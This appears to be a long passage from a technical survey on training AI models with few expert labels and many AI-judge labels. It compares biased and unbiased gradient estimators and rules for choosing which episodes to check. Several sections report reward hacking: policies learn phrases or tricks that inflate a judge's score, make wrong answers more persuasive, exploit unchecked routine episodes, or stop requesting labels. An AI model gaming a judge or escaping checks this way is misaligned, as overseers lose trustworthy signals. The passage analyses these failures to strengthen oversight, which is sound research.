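To make the episodes match, the algorithm starts both from the same state and uses the same random numbers to choose actions. The actions can still differ once the robot reaches different states in the two environments. The algorithm estimates $c$ from a running average that includes the current batch, so in practice the resulting estimate is only approximately unbiased.

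Liu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 20 runs per setting. Each update used 100 samples from the realistic environment and up to 100 times as many from the rough one. The environments differed in gravity or friction, by factors from 0.5 to 5. For a hopping robot and a two-legged walker, the method significantly beat training on realistic episodes alone in all eight settings where the factor was between 0.5 and 2. At a factor of 5, both the correlation and the benefit nearly vanished.

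The third robot, modelled loosely on a cheetah, learned badly from the rough simulator. The method had almost no effect on this robot when the simulators differed moderately, and it became unstable late in training when they differed by a factor of 5. Across all 15 settings, the method's median final score fell below half that of realistic training once, compared with five times for training only on the rough simulator. Methods that rely more heavily on the rough simulator sometimes scored higher, but one of them also fell below half five times.

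In another experiment, the rough simulator gave the exact opposite of the true reward, and the method remained effective. A reversed reward is still strongly correlated with the true one, so the simulator remains informative and the estimated $c$ changes sign. PP-SSL could not use a reversed predictor because its $\lambda$ cannot go below 0.

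## Should the signal stay unbiased when labels are very scarce?

PP-SSL and the residual-corrected estimator give human labels enough weight to cancel the predictor's errors on average. With only ten human labels, that correction is very noisy, and extra AI labels don't reduce that noise. *ABC-Align* argues for accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. The argument is strong when the predictor's errors stay the same throughout training, but training a policy on the predictor can make the predictor's errors more common.

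### The least noise an unbiased signal can have

PP-SSL steps along $g_L+\lambda(\tilde g_U-\tilde g_L)$, where $g_L$ uses the human labels and the other two gradients use the AI's guesses. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one example's gradient with a human label, $\sigma_f^2$ the variance with an AI label, and $\kappa$ the covariance of the two on the same example. With $n$ human labels and $N$ AI labels, the variance of the step is

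$$\frac{\sigma^2-2\lambda\kappa+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

More AI labels shrink only the last term. The first is smallest at $\lambda=\kappa/\sigma_f^2$, where it equals

$$\frac Sn,\qquad S=\sigma^2-\frac{\kappa^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

This $S$ is a single number, unrelated to the vector $S$ in the policy gradient. No unbiased estimator of this form can have a variance below $S/n$, however many AI labels the developer adds.

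$S$ also equals $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human-label and AI-label gradients. It is the variance in the human-label gradient that rescaling the AI-label gradient cannot account for. When $\rho$ is 0.9, $S$ is $0.19\sigma^2$, so ten human labels plus unlimited AI labels are as good as about 53 human labels alone.

$S$ is zero only if, after subtracting each gradient's average, one gradient is the same constant multiple of the other on every example. An AI judge that always agrees with the experts meets this condition. If the experts' verdicts are partly random, so that two reviewers might score the same answer differently, $S$ stays above zero even with the best possible predictor.

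*ABC-Align* also cites a related limit on evaluation. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Giving the human labels less weight

The biased alternative adds a weight $a$ on the human correction:

$$\hat g=\tilde g_L+a(g_L-\tilde g_L)+b(\tilde g_U-\tilde g_L)$$

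Setting $a=1$ gives PP-SSL, and setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ gives training on AI labels alone. The last bracket averages to zero, so only $a$ affects the bias. With a policy gradient, the policy trains on average toward the reward $(1-a)f+aR$.

Let $B$ be the predictor's gradient bias, meaning the distance between the average gradient with AI labels and the average gradient with human labels. The bias of $\hat g$ is then $(1-a)B$. With unlimited AI labels and the best choice of $b$, the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is

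$$(1-a)^2B^2+a^2\frac Sn$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

and the mean squared error at that point is $a^*S/n$. The table shows the results for $S=1$ and $n=10$.

| Gradient bias $B$ | Best weight $a^*$ | Error with AI labels alone | Error at $a^*$ | Lowest unbiased error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
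| 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.1 |

With an accurate predictor, accepting bias cuts the error by a factor of 11. With a poor one it saves only 9%. The formula becomes easier to interpret when inverted:

$$\frac{1}{\text{error}}=\frac nS+\frac1{B^2}$$

The predictor is worth $S/B^2$ extra human labels. That is 100 labels at $B=0.1$ and a single label at $B=1$.

### Noise averages out over training, but bias does not

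The optimal weight minimises the error of a single step, but training takes many steps. Suppose the developer takes 100 steps with ten fresh labels at each, while the true gradient barely changes. With a bias of $B=0.1$ and a weight of $a=0.09$, nearly all the noise averages out but the bias remains, leaving a squared error of about 0.008. The unbiased signal's squared error falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The developer has now used 1,000 labels, and the predictor is worth only 100. So $n$ should count all the fresh labels that bear on the same decision, not just those in one batch.

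If training reuses the same ten labels at every step, whatever is unusual about those ten also repeats. The unbiased signal's error therefore stays near 0.1, and the biased signal keeps its advantage.

The convergence proof in *ABC-Align* has the same feature. For a step size $\alpha$ of at most $1/L$, it bounds the average squared gradient over $T$ steps by

$$\frac{2\Delta}{\alpha T}+\overline{(1-a)^2B^2}+\alpha L\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}$$

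where bars denote averages over the steps, and $\Delta$ and $L$ are as in the earlier bound for stochastic gradient descent. Smaller steps reduce the variance term but leave the bias term unchanged.

An extension of the method removes the bias gradually. It keeps a running average of the difference between the AI-label and human-label gradients and subtracts $1-a$ times that average from each step. The average has to adapt much faster than the model changes. The paper gives a rate for one schedule, on which the bound falls only in proportion to $1/\log T$, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it.

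### Estimating the bias from the same few labels

Nobody knows $B$ in advance, so the developer has to estimate it from the same scarce labels. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for medical research in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. In that setting, a small randomised trial gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, and a large observational study gives a precise but possibly biased one. They explain that when the target is a single number, no way of combining the two beats the unbiased estimate at every level of bias. Each method has a "bias threshold" above which it does worse than the unbiased estimate.

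Their own method estimates the best weight from the data. Its error never exceeds a fixed multiple of the unbiased estimate's error, and it approaches the unbiased estimate when the bias is very large. The danger is therefore a moderate bias, large enough to do harm but too small to detect reliably. With $S=1$ and ten labels, an estimate of a one-dimensional bias has a standard error of at least 0.32, so the developer could not tell $B=0.1$, where the best weight is 0.09, from $B=0.3$, where it is 0.47.

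The result is less discouraging for gradients because they have many components. In three or more dimensions, some estimators that shrink toward a guess always have a lower total squared error than the plain average. But Oberst and colleagues note that this advantage need not hold for any particular component. A biased gradient could therefore be more accurate overall but less accurate in the few directions that control a rare kind of misbehaviour.

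*ABC-Align* estimates the weights in two ways. For grading models and DPO, the algorithm adjusts $a$ and $b$ after each step. PP-SSL could tune $\lambda$ by shortening the combined gradient, because the gradient's average was the same for every $\lambda$. Changing $a$ changes the average, so a gradient might be short only because the bias from the AI's errors opposes the true gradient. To correct for this, the algorithm splits each labelled batch in half, uses the halves to estimate how much the bias and the true gradient point in the same direction, and removes that effect before tuning.

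For reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing, the algorithm estimates $B$ and the variances from the current batch and puts them into the formula for $a^*$. The weights then depend on the same labels they multiply, so the error formula no longer holds exactly. Using the previous batch's estimates would fix this, but the estimates would be one step out of date.

### Results with 1% to 30% human labels

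The experiments compared ABC-Align with three alternatives: training on the human labels only, pooling human and AI labels without any correction, and PP-SSL.

In the reward-model experiments, the researchers trained only the final scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of pairs and simulated AI labels for the rest by randomly flipping some of the true preferences. With 1% human labels and 20% of the AI labels flipped, ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. Random flips are fairly easy to handle because they make the trained model less confident without biasing it towards any particular kind of answer.

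The researchers also used labels from real reward models, whose disagreements with people clustered around features such as length and formatting. For DPO, they trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, with 10% of the AI labels flipped. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Task and source of AI labels | Human labels | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
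|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, judge agrees with people 82% of the time | 5% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Reward model, 74% agreement | 5% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| Reward model, 66% agreement | 5% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Reward model, untrained judge, 50% agreement | 5% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |
| DPO, random flips | 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| DPO, random flips | 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

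ABC-Align did best in every row, and in DPO it did better with 5% human labels than training on human labels alone did with 30%. The five-point gain with the untrained judge is odd, because that judge's labels carry no information about human preferences. Mixing them in may have kept the model from overfitting the human labels. If so, the same effect could account for part of the gain in the other rows. Also, the DPO figures measure how well the policy ranks existing answers, not the quality of the answers it writes.

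The last experiment used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Llama-3.2-3B wrote eight answers to each grade-school mathematics problem. A program checked the answers on 5%, 10% or 30% of the problems, and a noisy reward model graded the rest. The researchers normalised the two kinds of reward separately before mixing their gradients. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of test problems with 5% of problems checked and 75.2% with 30%, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than PP-SSL.

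The GRPO experiment most closely matches how developers would use sparse oversight, because the policy could change its answers in response to the reward model. However, the policy had limited room to persuade the grader of something false, because the questions were grade-school level and a program could check the answers.

### How training can enlarge the bias

Measuring $B$ at the start of training only tells a developer about the answers the policy writes at that point. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flattering phrase that raises an AI judge's score by 1 and has no effect on quality. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, with strength $\beta$. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the judge's score. The odds of the phrase therefore grow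 by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

At $\beta=0.2$, the phrase ends up in about 13% of answers, and at $\beta=0.1$ in about 96%. The judge's average error rises from 0.001 to 0.13 and 0.96 respectively, even though the judge has not changed.

*CriticHack* (2026), which tests learned visual rewards for robots, uses the same formula to predict which outcomes training will amplify. It describes cases where overall task success rises while one failure becomes more common. A developer who tracked only average success would conclude the predictor was working.

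Switching judges may not help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes policies that learned to make wrong answers more convincing to a judge without improving accuracy. These answers also fooled judges from other model families. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between predicted and true reward grew predictably with the strength of optimisation.

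Training can still reinforce such an exploit if human labels have a small weight. Suppose a trick makes the judge give a failing answer 1 when experts would give it 0, while honest answers get 0.8 from both. The policy trains on $(1-a)f+aR$, so the trick's average reward is $1-a$. At $a=0.09$ that is 0.91, which is more than honest answers get, so training makes the trick more common. Training discourages the trick only when $a$ is above 0.2.

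An adaptive method would eventually raise the weight, because $B$ grows as the trick spreads. But with $S=1$ and $n=10$, $a^*$ exceeds 0.2 only once $B$ exceeds about 0.16. With 1,000 labels, that threshold is about 0.016. The formula therefore allows more exploitation when there are fewer labels. An unbiased signal gives the trick an average score of 0 from the start, although noise can hide this for a long time. If 1% of answers use the trick, about 90% of batches with ten random labels contain no labelled example of it.

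### Why a biased reward can still speed up learning

Unbiasedness isn't the same as fast learning. Let $\mathbf B$ be the predictor's gradient bias as a vector. For a small step along the predictor's average gradient, the true reward rises in proportion to

$$\nabla J\cdot(\nabla J+\mathbf B)=\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2+\nabla J\cdot\mathbf B$$

If $\mathbf B$ is as long as the true gradient, the reward rises twice as fast when $\mathbf B$ points the same way as the gradient and stops rising when it points the opposite way. The formula for $a^*$ uses only the length of $\mathbf B$, so it gives the same value in both cases.

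Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that helpful bias occurs in practice. They used a strong reward model as the true reward and relabelled UltraFeedback with it. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of data and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, for six passes over the prompts. For comparison, they trained Pythia-2.8B directly on the true reward. All the rewards were on the same scale.

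In the first couple of passes, training on a weaker reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, because the weaker models spread their scores more widely. The variance of the scores across the starting policy's answers was 0.63 for one weaker model and 0.26 for the true reward. The policy can learn which answers to prefer from this spread, but not from the sampling noise that checking adds. Razin and colleagues proved that learning is slow when the spread is very small, however accurate the ranking. With a reward that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11, the policy learned significantly more slowly than it did with less accurate models.

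With longer training on the weaker reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner than with direct training and could fall. The early advantage therefore came from faster movement in a roughly right direction, and it did not last once the reward models' errors began to affect the results. Training tended to go worst with reward models that scored other systems' answers accurately but the policy's own answers poorly.

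A follow-up by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), sorts reward errors by their effect on training. An error can help if it gives a low score to a common but mediocre answer. Suppose a policy has an average reward of 0.2, and 30% of its attempts produce a mediocre answer worth 0.5 while 1% produce an excellent one worth 1. In the simplest version of their model, the push toward each answer is its probability times its reward minus the average, or 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.008 for the excellent one. Training can therefore get stuck on mediocre work. A judge that wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0 would prevent this.

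Shang and colleagues also proved that errors on very unlikely answers barely affect training, provided the answers' starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a longer one, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the example of the flattering phrase. The proofs also assume exact gradients and a single prompt.

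### Training on a proxy and refreshing it with expert feedback

Another approach trains the policy entirely on a predictor, or proxy, and uses the expert labels to correct that proxy. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* on two tasks that are hard to grade automatically. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both, the proxy was a copy of the model being trained.

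The basic cycle is to train against the proxy until the expert's scores start to fall, collect written expert feedback on fresh answers, update the proxy, and continue. Ye and Benton measured each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on expert scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scores.

| Method | Stories: share of improvement | Stories: saving in expert samples | Research plans: share of improvement | Research plans: saving in expert samples |
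|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified proxy, stopped when expert scores fell | 8% | not stated | 39% | not stated |
| Feedback added to the proxy's prompt | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on smaller batches of feedback | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on the largest batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | less than 10 times fewer |

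Changing the prompt did no better on research plans than leaving the proxy unmodified. Fine-tuning worked much better, and it updated the proxy at fixed intervals rather than only after a failure. The smallest story run used 3,000 initial expert samples and 1,500 more in each round, so these reductions in label use do not show that the method works with ten or fifty labels.

The written feedback was important. When Ye and Benton trained the story proxy on the expert's numerical scores alone, with as much data as in the largest run, the policy began exploiting the proxy within 200 steps after every update. Inverse-probability weighting uses only numerical labels, so if a developer's experts can explain their verdicts, the weighted signal would discard those explanations.

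The experiments also support the concern about growing bias. Agreement between the proxy's scores and the expert's fell during training, and fell faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. Predictions from the gradients alone often had the expert's score rising when it was falling. Ye and Benton also restarted training from the original policy with proxies from different rounds. Training with proxies from later rounds produced the full improvement, but training with the first proxy, which had been trained only on the original policy's answers, did not.

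Ye and Benton used a language model as the expert and ran each method only once or twice. In the earlier *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran most methods eight times and found similar benefits and limits. They simulated human preferences with a large reward model and retrained a smaller one over four rounds, each with new labels on answers to 1,000 instructions. Training the smaller model on labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels. Gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage. Restarting from the original policy was safer but limited how far training could go.

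### Which conditions favour each strategy

No study here compares all three strategies on one task with the same label budget, so the choice depends partly on the formulas. A useful first step is to estimate how many human labels the predictor is worth, $S/B^2$. If a developer has 50 labels and a predictor worth 100, the biased mixture should give a more accurate gradient. This is especially likely when the dataset is fixed, the predictor's mistakes are mostly random, and training is short. ABC-Align's reward-model and DPO experiments fit this description well.

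The unbiased signal is better once the total number of fresh labels is well above $S/B^2$. It is also safer for long reinforcement learning runs, where a policy can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, and for behaviour whose rare failures matter more than average performance. However, it requires more labels or slower training, because at ten labels a batch the signal may be too noisy to correct anything quickly.

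Refreshing a proxy suits a developer who can pay for thousands of expert judgements, collect them in rounds and get written explanations. Because damage can be hard to reverse, the developer also needs to keep earlier versions of the policy and reserve some random checks to detect when the expert's scores fall.

Refreshing the predictor also works well with an unbiased correction, as long as each batch's random labels are used to correct the current predictor before they are used to retrain it. As the predictor improves, $S$ falls and the corrected signal becomes less noisy.

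## Which episodes should be checked?

The residual-corrected signal is unbiased for any checking probabilities above zero, so the developer can choose those that minimize noise. The best choice is to check more often when the predictor is likely to be far off or the episode has a large effect on the gradient, and less often when a check is expensive.

### The best probabilities for a fixed budget

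The correction adds this much variance to the policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)(R-f)^2\lVert S\rVert^2\Big]$$

Let $v$ be the expected value of $(R-f)^2\lVert S\rVert^2$ for an episode, given everything the developer knows when setting the checking probability $p$, and let $c$ be the cost of checking that episode. The checking probabilities affect the noise only through the term $\mathbb{E}[v/p]$. The developer wants to minimize this term while keeping the average spending per episode, $\mathbb{E}[cp]$, at a budget $K$.

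Raising $p$ slightly for one episode lowers the noise by $v/p^2$ per unit of probability and costs $c$ per unit. The last dollar spent on that episode therefore removes $v/(cp^2)$ of noise. If a dollar removes more noise from one episode than from another, the developer can reduce the total by moving money between them. At the best allocation $v/(cp^2)$ is the same for every episode, which gives

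$$p=\frac{K\sqrt{v/c}}{\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{vc}]},\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac vp\Big]=\frac{(\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{vc}])^2}{K}$$

The square root of $v$ is the typical size of the residual times the gradient norm $\lVert S\rVert$. Doubling the typical residual doubles the best checking probability, and quadrupling the cost of a check halves it. If the formula gives an episode a probability above 1, the developer always checks that episode and uses the same rule to divide the remaining budget among the others.

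For language models, answer length affects both $\lVert S\rVert$ and $c$. If $\lVert S\rVert^2$ grows in proportion to length, as Hao and colleagues assumed for their baseline, and reading time does too, the two effects cancel. Long answers then need extra checks only if the predictor is less accurate on them.

### Routine and risky episodes

Suppose 90% of episodes are routine, with a typical residual of 0.1, and 10% are risky, with a typical residual of 1.0. All checks cost the same, $\lVert S\rVert$ is 1 for every episode, and the developer can check 5% of episodes on average.

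| Rule | Routine episodes checked | Risky episodes checked | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal checking | 5% | 5% | 2.18 |
| In proportion to the typical residual | 2.6% | 26% | 0.72 |
| In proportion to the squared residual | 0.46% | 46% | 2.18 |

With equal checking, the noise term is 0.9 × 0.01/0.05 + 0.1 × 1/0.05 = 2.18, and nearly all of it comes from the risky episodes. The best rule reduces it to 0.72 by giving the risky tenth slightly more than half of the labels. Equal checking would have to cover 15% of episodes to do as well, so the best rule needs only a third as many labels.

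Checking in proportion to the squared residual goes too far. It is exactly as noisy as checking every episode with equal probability, because the few routine episodes that get checked now have weights of about 218. The two methods are equally noisy for any mixture of episodes, as long as no checking probability reaches 1.

The saving also depends on how much the residuals differ. If the routine episodes had a typical residual of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the best rule would reduce the noise term by only about 7%.

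Developers have to estimate these residuals from earlier checks or from the predictor's uncertainty. Bad estimates add noise but no bias. If the developer used the 2.6% and 26% rates when the routine residual was 0.5, the noise term would be 8.9, compared with 6.5 for equal checking.

Checking time matters because the cases that confuse a model often take people longer to judge too. Practitioners raised this problem in the comments on Hsu and Langford's *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, a blog post about algorithms that choose which examples to label. One had found that workers took about six times as long per word when they labelled selected words instead of whole sentences. Labelling selected words still gave better results, because the model could learn little from most words in a sentence.

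If a risky check takes four times as long as a routine one, the best ratio of risky to routine checking rates in the example falls from 10:1 to 5:1. In the hours needed to check 5% of both kinds of episode, the developer would check 2.2% of routine episodes and 11% of risky ones, for a noise term of 1.29. Keeping the 10:1 ratio would give 1.43, so a rough guess at the reviewing times is good enough.

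### Why not check only the most uncertain cases?

Spending the whole budget on risky episodes can bias the estimate, because no checks correct the predictor's errors on routine ones. If the predictor overrates every routine episode by 0.1, the estimated average stays 0.09 too high no matter how many episodes the developer collects. Checking half of the risky episodes and none of the others does reduce the noise term to 0.2, lower than under any rule in the table. But even under the best unbiased rule, the checks would add a standard error of less than 0.01 over 10,000 episodes, which is much smaller than the 0.09 bias.

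The danger grows during training because the predictor helps decide which episodes count as routine. Suppose the policy finds a phrase that makes an AI judge confidently overrate bad answers. Those answers look routine, so nobody checks them, and the policy can use the phrase more often. The developer would see no problem in the records, because they contain residuals only for cases where the judge was unsure.

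Giving every episode a minimum probability of being checked restores the guarantee. In the example, the developer could spend a tenth of the budget on uniform checks and allocate the rest by the best rule. This would check 2.9% of routine episodes and 24% of risky ones, and raise the noise term only from 0.722 to 0.727. The minimum also caps the weights, which limits the harm from bad estimates.

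The best rule for unbiased correction differs from the usual advice on choosing labels to learn from. If experts disagree at random about some kind of episode, $v$ is large even when the predictor gives the correct average, so the formula assigns many checks to those episodes. Those checks would do little to improve a reward model, but they are needed here because the experts' disagreement enters the gradient with each check, multiplied by $1/p$.

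### Importance weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford addressed the same failure in supervised learning. Some earlier algorithms that chose their own labels could settle on the wrong predictor even with an unlimited budget, unless one of the candidate predictors fitted the data perfectly. The weights in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* prevent this. One version of the algorithm, called loss-weighting, sets $p$ by how much the remaining candidates disagree:

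1. Keep only the candidate predictors whose weighted average loss so far is close to the lowest.
2. Find the largest difference in loss that any two of them could have on the new example, whatever its label. Losses run from 0 to 1, so this difference can serve as the probability $p$.
3. Request the label with probability $p$ and store it with the usual weight.
4. Select the predictor with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

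Hsu and Langford point out that the weights also let a developer reuse the labelled examples later to train a different kind of predictor.

The general guarantee covers any way of setting $p$ that never goes below some minimum $p_{\min}$. Let $L(h)$ be the true average loss of predictor $h$ and $L_T(h)$ the weighted estimate after $T$ examples. With $|H|$ candidates, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

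$$|L_T(h)-L(h)|\le\frac{\sqrt2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

The error shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so the algorithm converges to the best candidate for any distribution of data. The bound is looser when $p_{\min}$ is low. In the worst case, the algorithm needs $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as many at $p_{\min}=0.1$.

Loss-weighting has a second guarantee that does not require a minimum $p$. Its $p$ is always at least as large as the difference in loss between any two remaining candidates, so that difference divided by $p$ never exceeds 1. Where the candidates all agree, $p$ can be zero, because a label would not help choose between them. For a policy gradient, $p$ must stay above zero even there, because the gradient averages over all episodes, including those where every candidate reward model gives the same wrong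 score.

The experiments showed moderate savings in labels. In telling handwritten 3s from 5s, loss-weighting requested fewer than a third of the labels and matched a learner that saw all of them. A simpler version measured disagreement among ten decision trees and never let $p$ fall below 0.1. On the same images, it used 65.6% of the labels and did as well as full labelling. On five other datasets, it used 40% to 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 points lower than with full labelling to 0.8 points higher.

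Beygelzimer and colleagues also constructed problems that limit how many labels any such algorithm can save. If the best candidate predictor is wrong a fraction $\eta$ of the time, choosing which labels to collect reduces the number needed on these problems by at most a factor of about $1/\eta$, ignoring constants. For an error rate of 10%, that is roughly tenfold.

The weighting scheme is still a standard example in learning theory. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) uses it to study learners whose data depend on their own earlier choices.

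### Oversampling high-stakes decisions

Christiano proposed a related use of weights for deciding which situations a system should train on. One decision might be worth a cent to a user and another $10,000. If both kinds are equally common, training can more or less ignore the small ones. The problem is harder when small decisions are so much more common that the two kinds matter about equally in total.

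Suppose one decision in 1,000 matters 1,000 times as much as the others. About 37% of ordinary batches of 1,000 contain no high-stakes decision. When one appears, its reward can outweigh the rest of the batch. Christiano suggested training on high-stakes decisions more often and scaling their rewards down by the same factor, which leaves their total contribution unchanged.

If half of the training episodes are high-stakes, they appear 500 times as often as in real use, so the developer divides their rewards by 500. A reward of 1,000 becomes 2. Ordinary decisions appear about half as often as in real use, so the developer roughly doubles their rewards, and a reward of 1 also becomes about 2. All the rewards are then similar in size, which suits standard training algorithms much better.

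This method requires the developer to choose which situations the system faces, whereas sparse checking selects from episodes that have already happened. The developer can still account for stakes when choosing checks. If the label measures how much a decision matters, mistakes about high-stakes decisions produce large residuals, so the formula for $p$ already gives those decisions more checks.

Oversampling repeats existing cases without adding new ones, so if a kind of emergency has happened only three times, the system still gets little evidence about a fourth. Christiano thought lessons from ordinary decisions might partly transfer, and he suggested using simulations to find obvious mistakes, but he did not think anyone really knew how to handle rare, high-stakes decisions.

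### Recent methods select without weights

Four recent papers report large savings from choosing carefully what to label, and all accept some bias instead of using inverse-probability weights. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) select which states in a fixed set of recordings to label with rewards. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sends difficult comparisons to a stronger AI judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, selects pairs of answers for people to compare.

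| Work | What stands in for missing labels | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhari and colleagues | A reward of zero | 7.7 out of a possible 8.0 on one small task with half the states labelled |
| Zhang and colleagues | A cautious reward model | 95% of the full-label score with 0.15% to 3.17% of states labelled |
| Xu and colleagues | A fast reward model | 89.2% accuracy with 9.2% of comparisons sent to the judge, against 92.3% with all of them |
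| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model updated throughout training | Fewer than 20,000 labels match 200,000 |

Replacing missing rewards with zero makes the choice of labels especially important, because an unlabelled trap then looks as harmless as an empty corridor. This helps explain why the best selections in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments labelled traps early. No simple rule was best on every task. In a task with two rooms joined by a doorway, labelling a random half of the states scored 0.7 out of 1, while rules that favoured often-visited or high-value states scored only 0.2. The doorway was crucial, but the recordings seldom passed through it. On a cliff-walking task, the random half did much worse, scoring −1,236 against −87 for labelling the states that the latest policy visited most.

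Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which states to label. Their method, SURE, multiplies the reward model's uncertainty about a state by an estimate of how likely that state is to lead to others that look valuable. It labels the state with the highest product, updates the reward model and the policy, and repeats. On a large maze, SURE needed labels for 0.15% of states to reach 95% of the score achieved with full labels. Selecting by uncertainty alone needed 2.79%, and random selection needed 2.88%. Across two mazes and a simulated running robot, SURE used 10 to 19 times fewer labels than random selection.

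This follows from the mathematics behind SURE, in which the policy's shortfall depends on uncertainty about the rewards in states that the best policy would visit, so labels for other states are mostly wasted. The gradient norm in the formula for $p$ similarly directs checks to episodes that would change the policy.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between a reward model's score being uncertain because its training data contained few similar answers and being uncertain because people disagree. Their method consults a stronger judge only in the first case, since the judge cannot settle a matter of taste. When the method sent 24% of the comparisons in one benchmark to the judge, accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 88.2% when the same number were chosen at random. The selected comparisons were also harder, so the evaluation took 540 seconds instead of 361.

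The gains carried over to training, but were small. A model trained with 18% of comparisons sent to the judge won 29.8% of its contests on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. Random selection at a similar rate gave 28.5%, and using no judge gave 28.1%.

That comparison doesn't test inverse-probability weighting, because the random version also had no weights. On average, the random version's signal was less than a fifth of the way from the reward model's verdict to the judge's.

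Asghari and colleagues ask for one comparison on every prompt, so their method saves labels by choosing which answers to compare. The language model writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer in each pair people would prefer. The method selects the pair where the predictions vary most. This avoids wasted questions, such as asking someone to choose between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

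Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The baseline collected all of its labels on the original model's answers, while the new method kept updating both models as labels arrived. A version that kept updating both models but chose pairs at random also did much better than the baseline. The report's larger figure, a thousandfold saving at one million labels, is an extrapolation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the feedback, so the results don't yet show how many labels the method would save with real people.

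A developer can turn any of these selection scores into probabilities, add a minimum, and weight the results. None of the four papers tested this, so it is unclear how much of the savings would remain. The developer can also split the budget, using carefully selected labels to improve the reward model and a smaller random set to correct it without bias.

### Agents that pay to see their rewards

In the active variant of Christiano's 2016 problem, the system decides when to observe its reward, and each observation carries a penalty. Krueger and colleagues studied repeated choices among a few options and measured regret, the total amount the system loses compared with always choosing the best option and never observing its reward.

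If an agent is penalized each time it observes a reward, its worst-case regret over $n$ rounds grows as $n^{2/3}$, instead of $n^{1/2}$ without the penalty. For a million rounds, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The difference comes from options that are nearly as good as each other. An ordinary agent loses very little while it tries to tell them apart, but a penalized agent incurs the full penalty each time it looks.

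The best strategy is to observe for a while and then stop permanently, because information is worth less when fewer rounds remain in which to use it. Deciding when to stop is difficult because one more observation rarely changes which option seems best, so a rule that evaluates only the next observation stops too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimated how many observations in a row it would take to change that choice, and compared their total cost with the expected loss from stopping now. In their experiments, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked more reliably across different observation costs.

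In tasks with several steps, observing some rewards has no value. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position cannot improve a player's choices. By contrast, Schulze and Evans describe a task with an early fork in which the agent should observe every reward, because all of them affect which branch is better.

These strategies suit an agent learning a fixed task, but they are risky for oversight. Once the agent stops requesting labels, $p$ is zero, and no one would notice if its behaviour or the task later changed. A developer who lets the agent request labels should therefore keep some random checks that the agent does not control.

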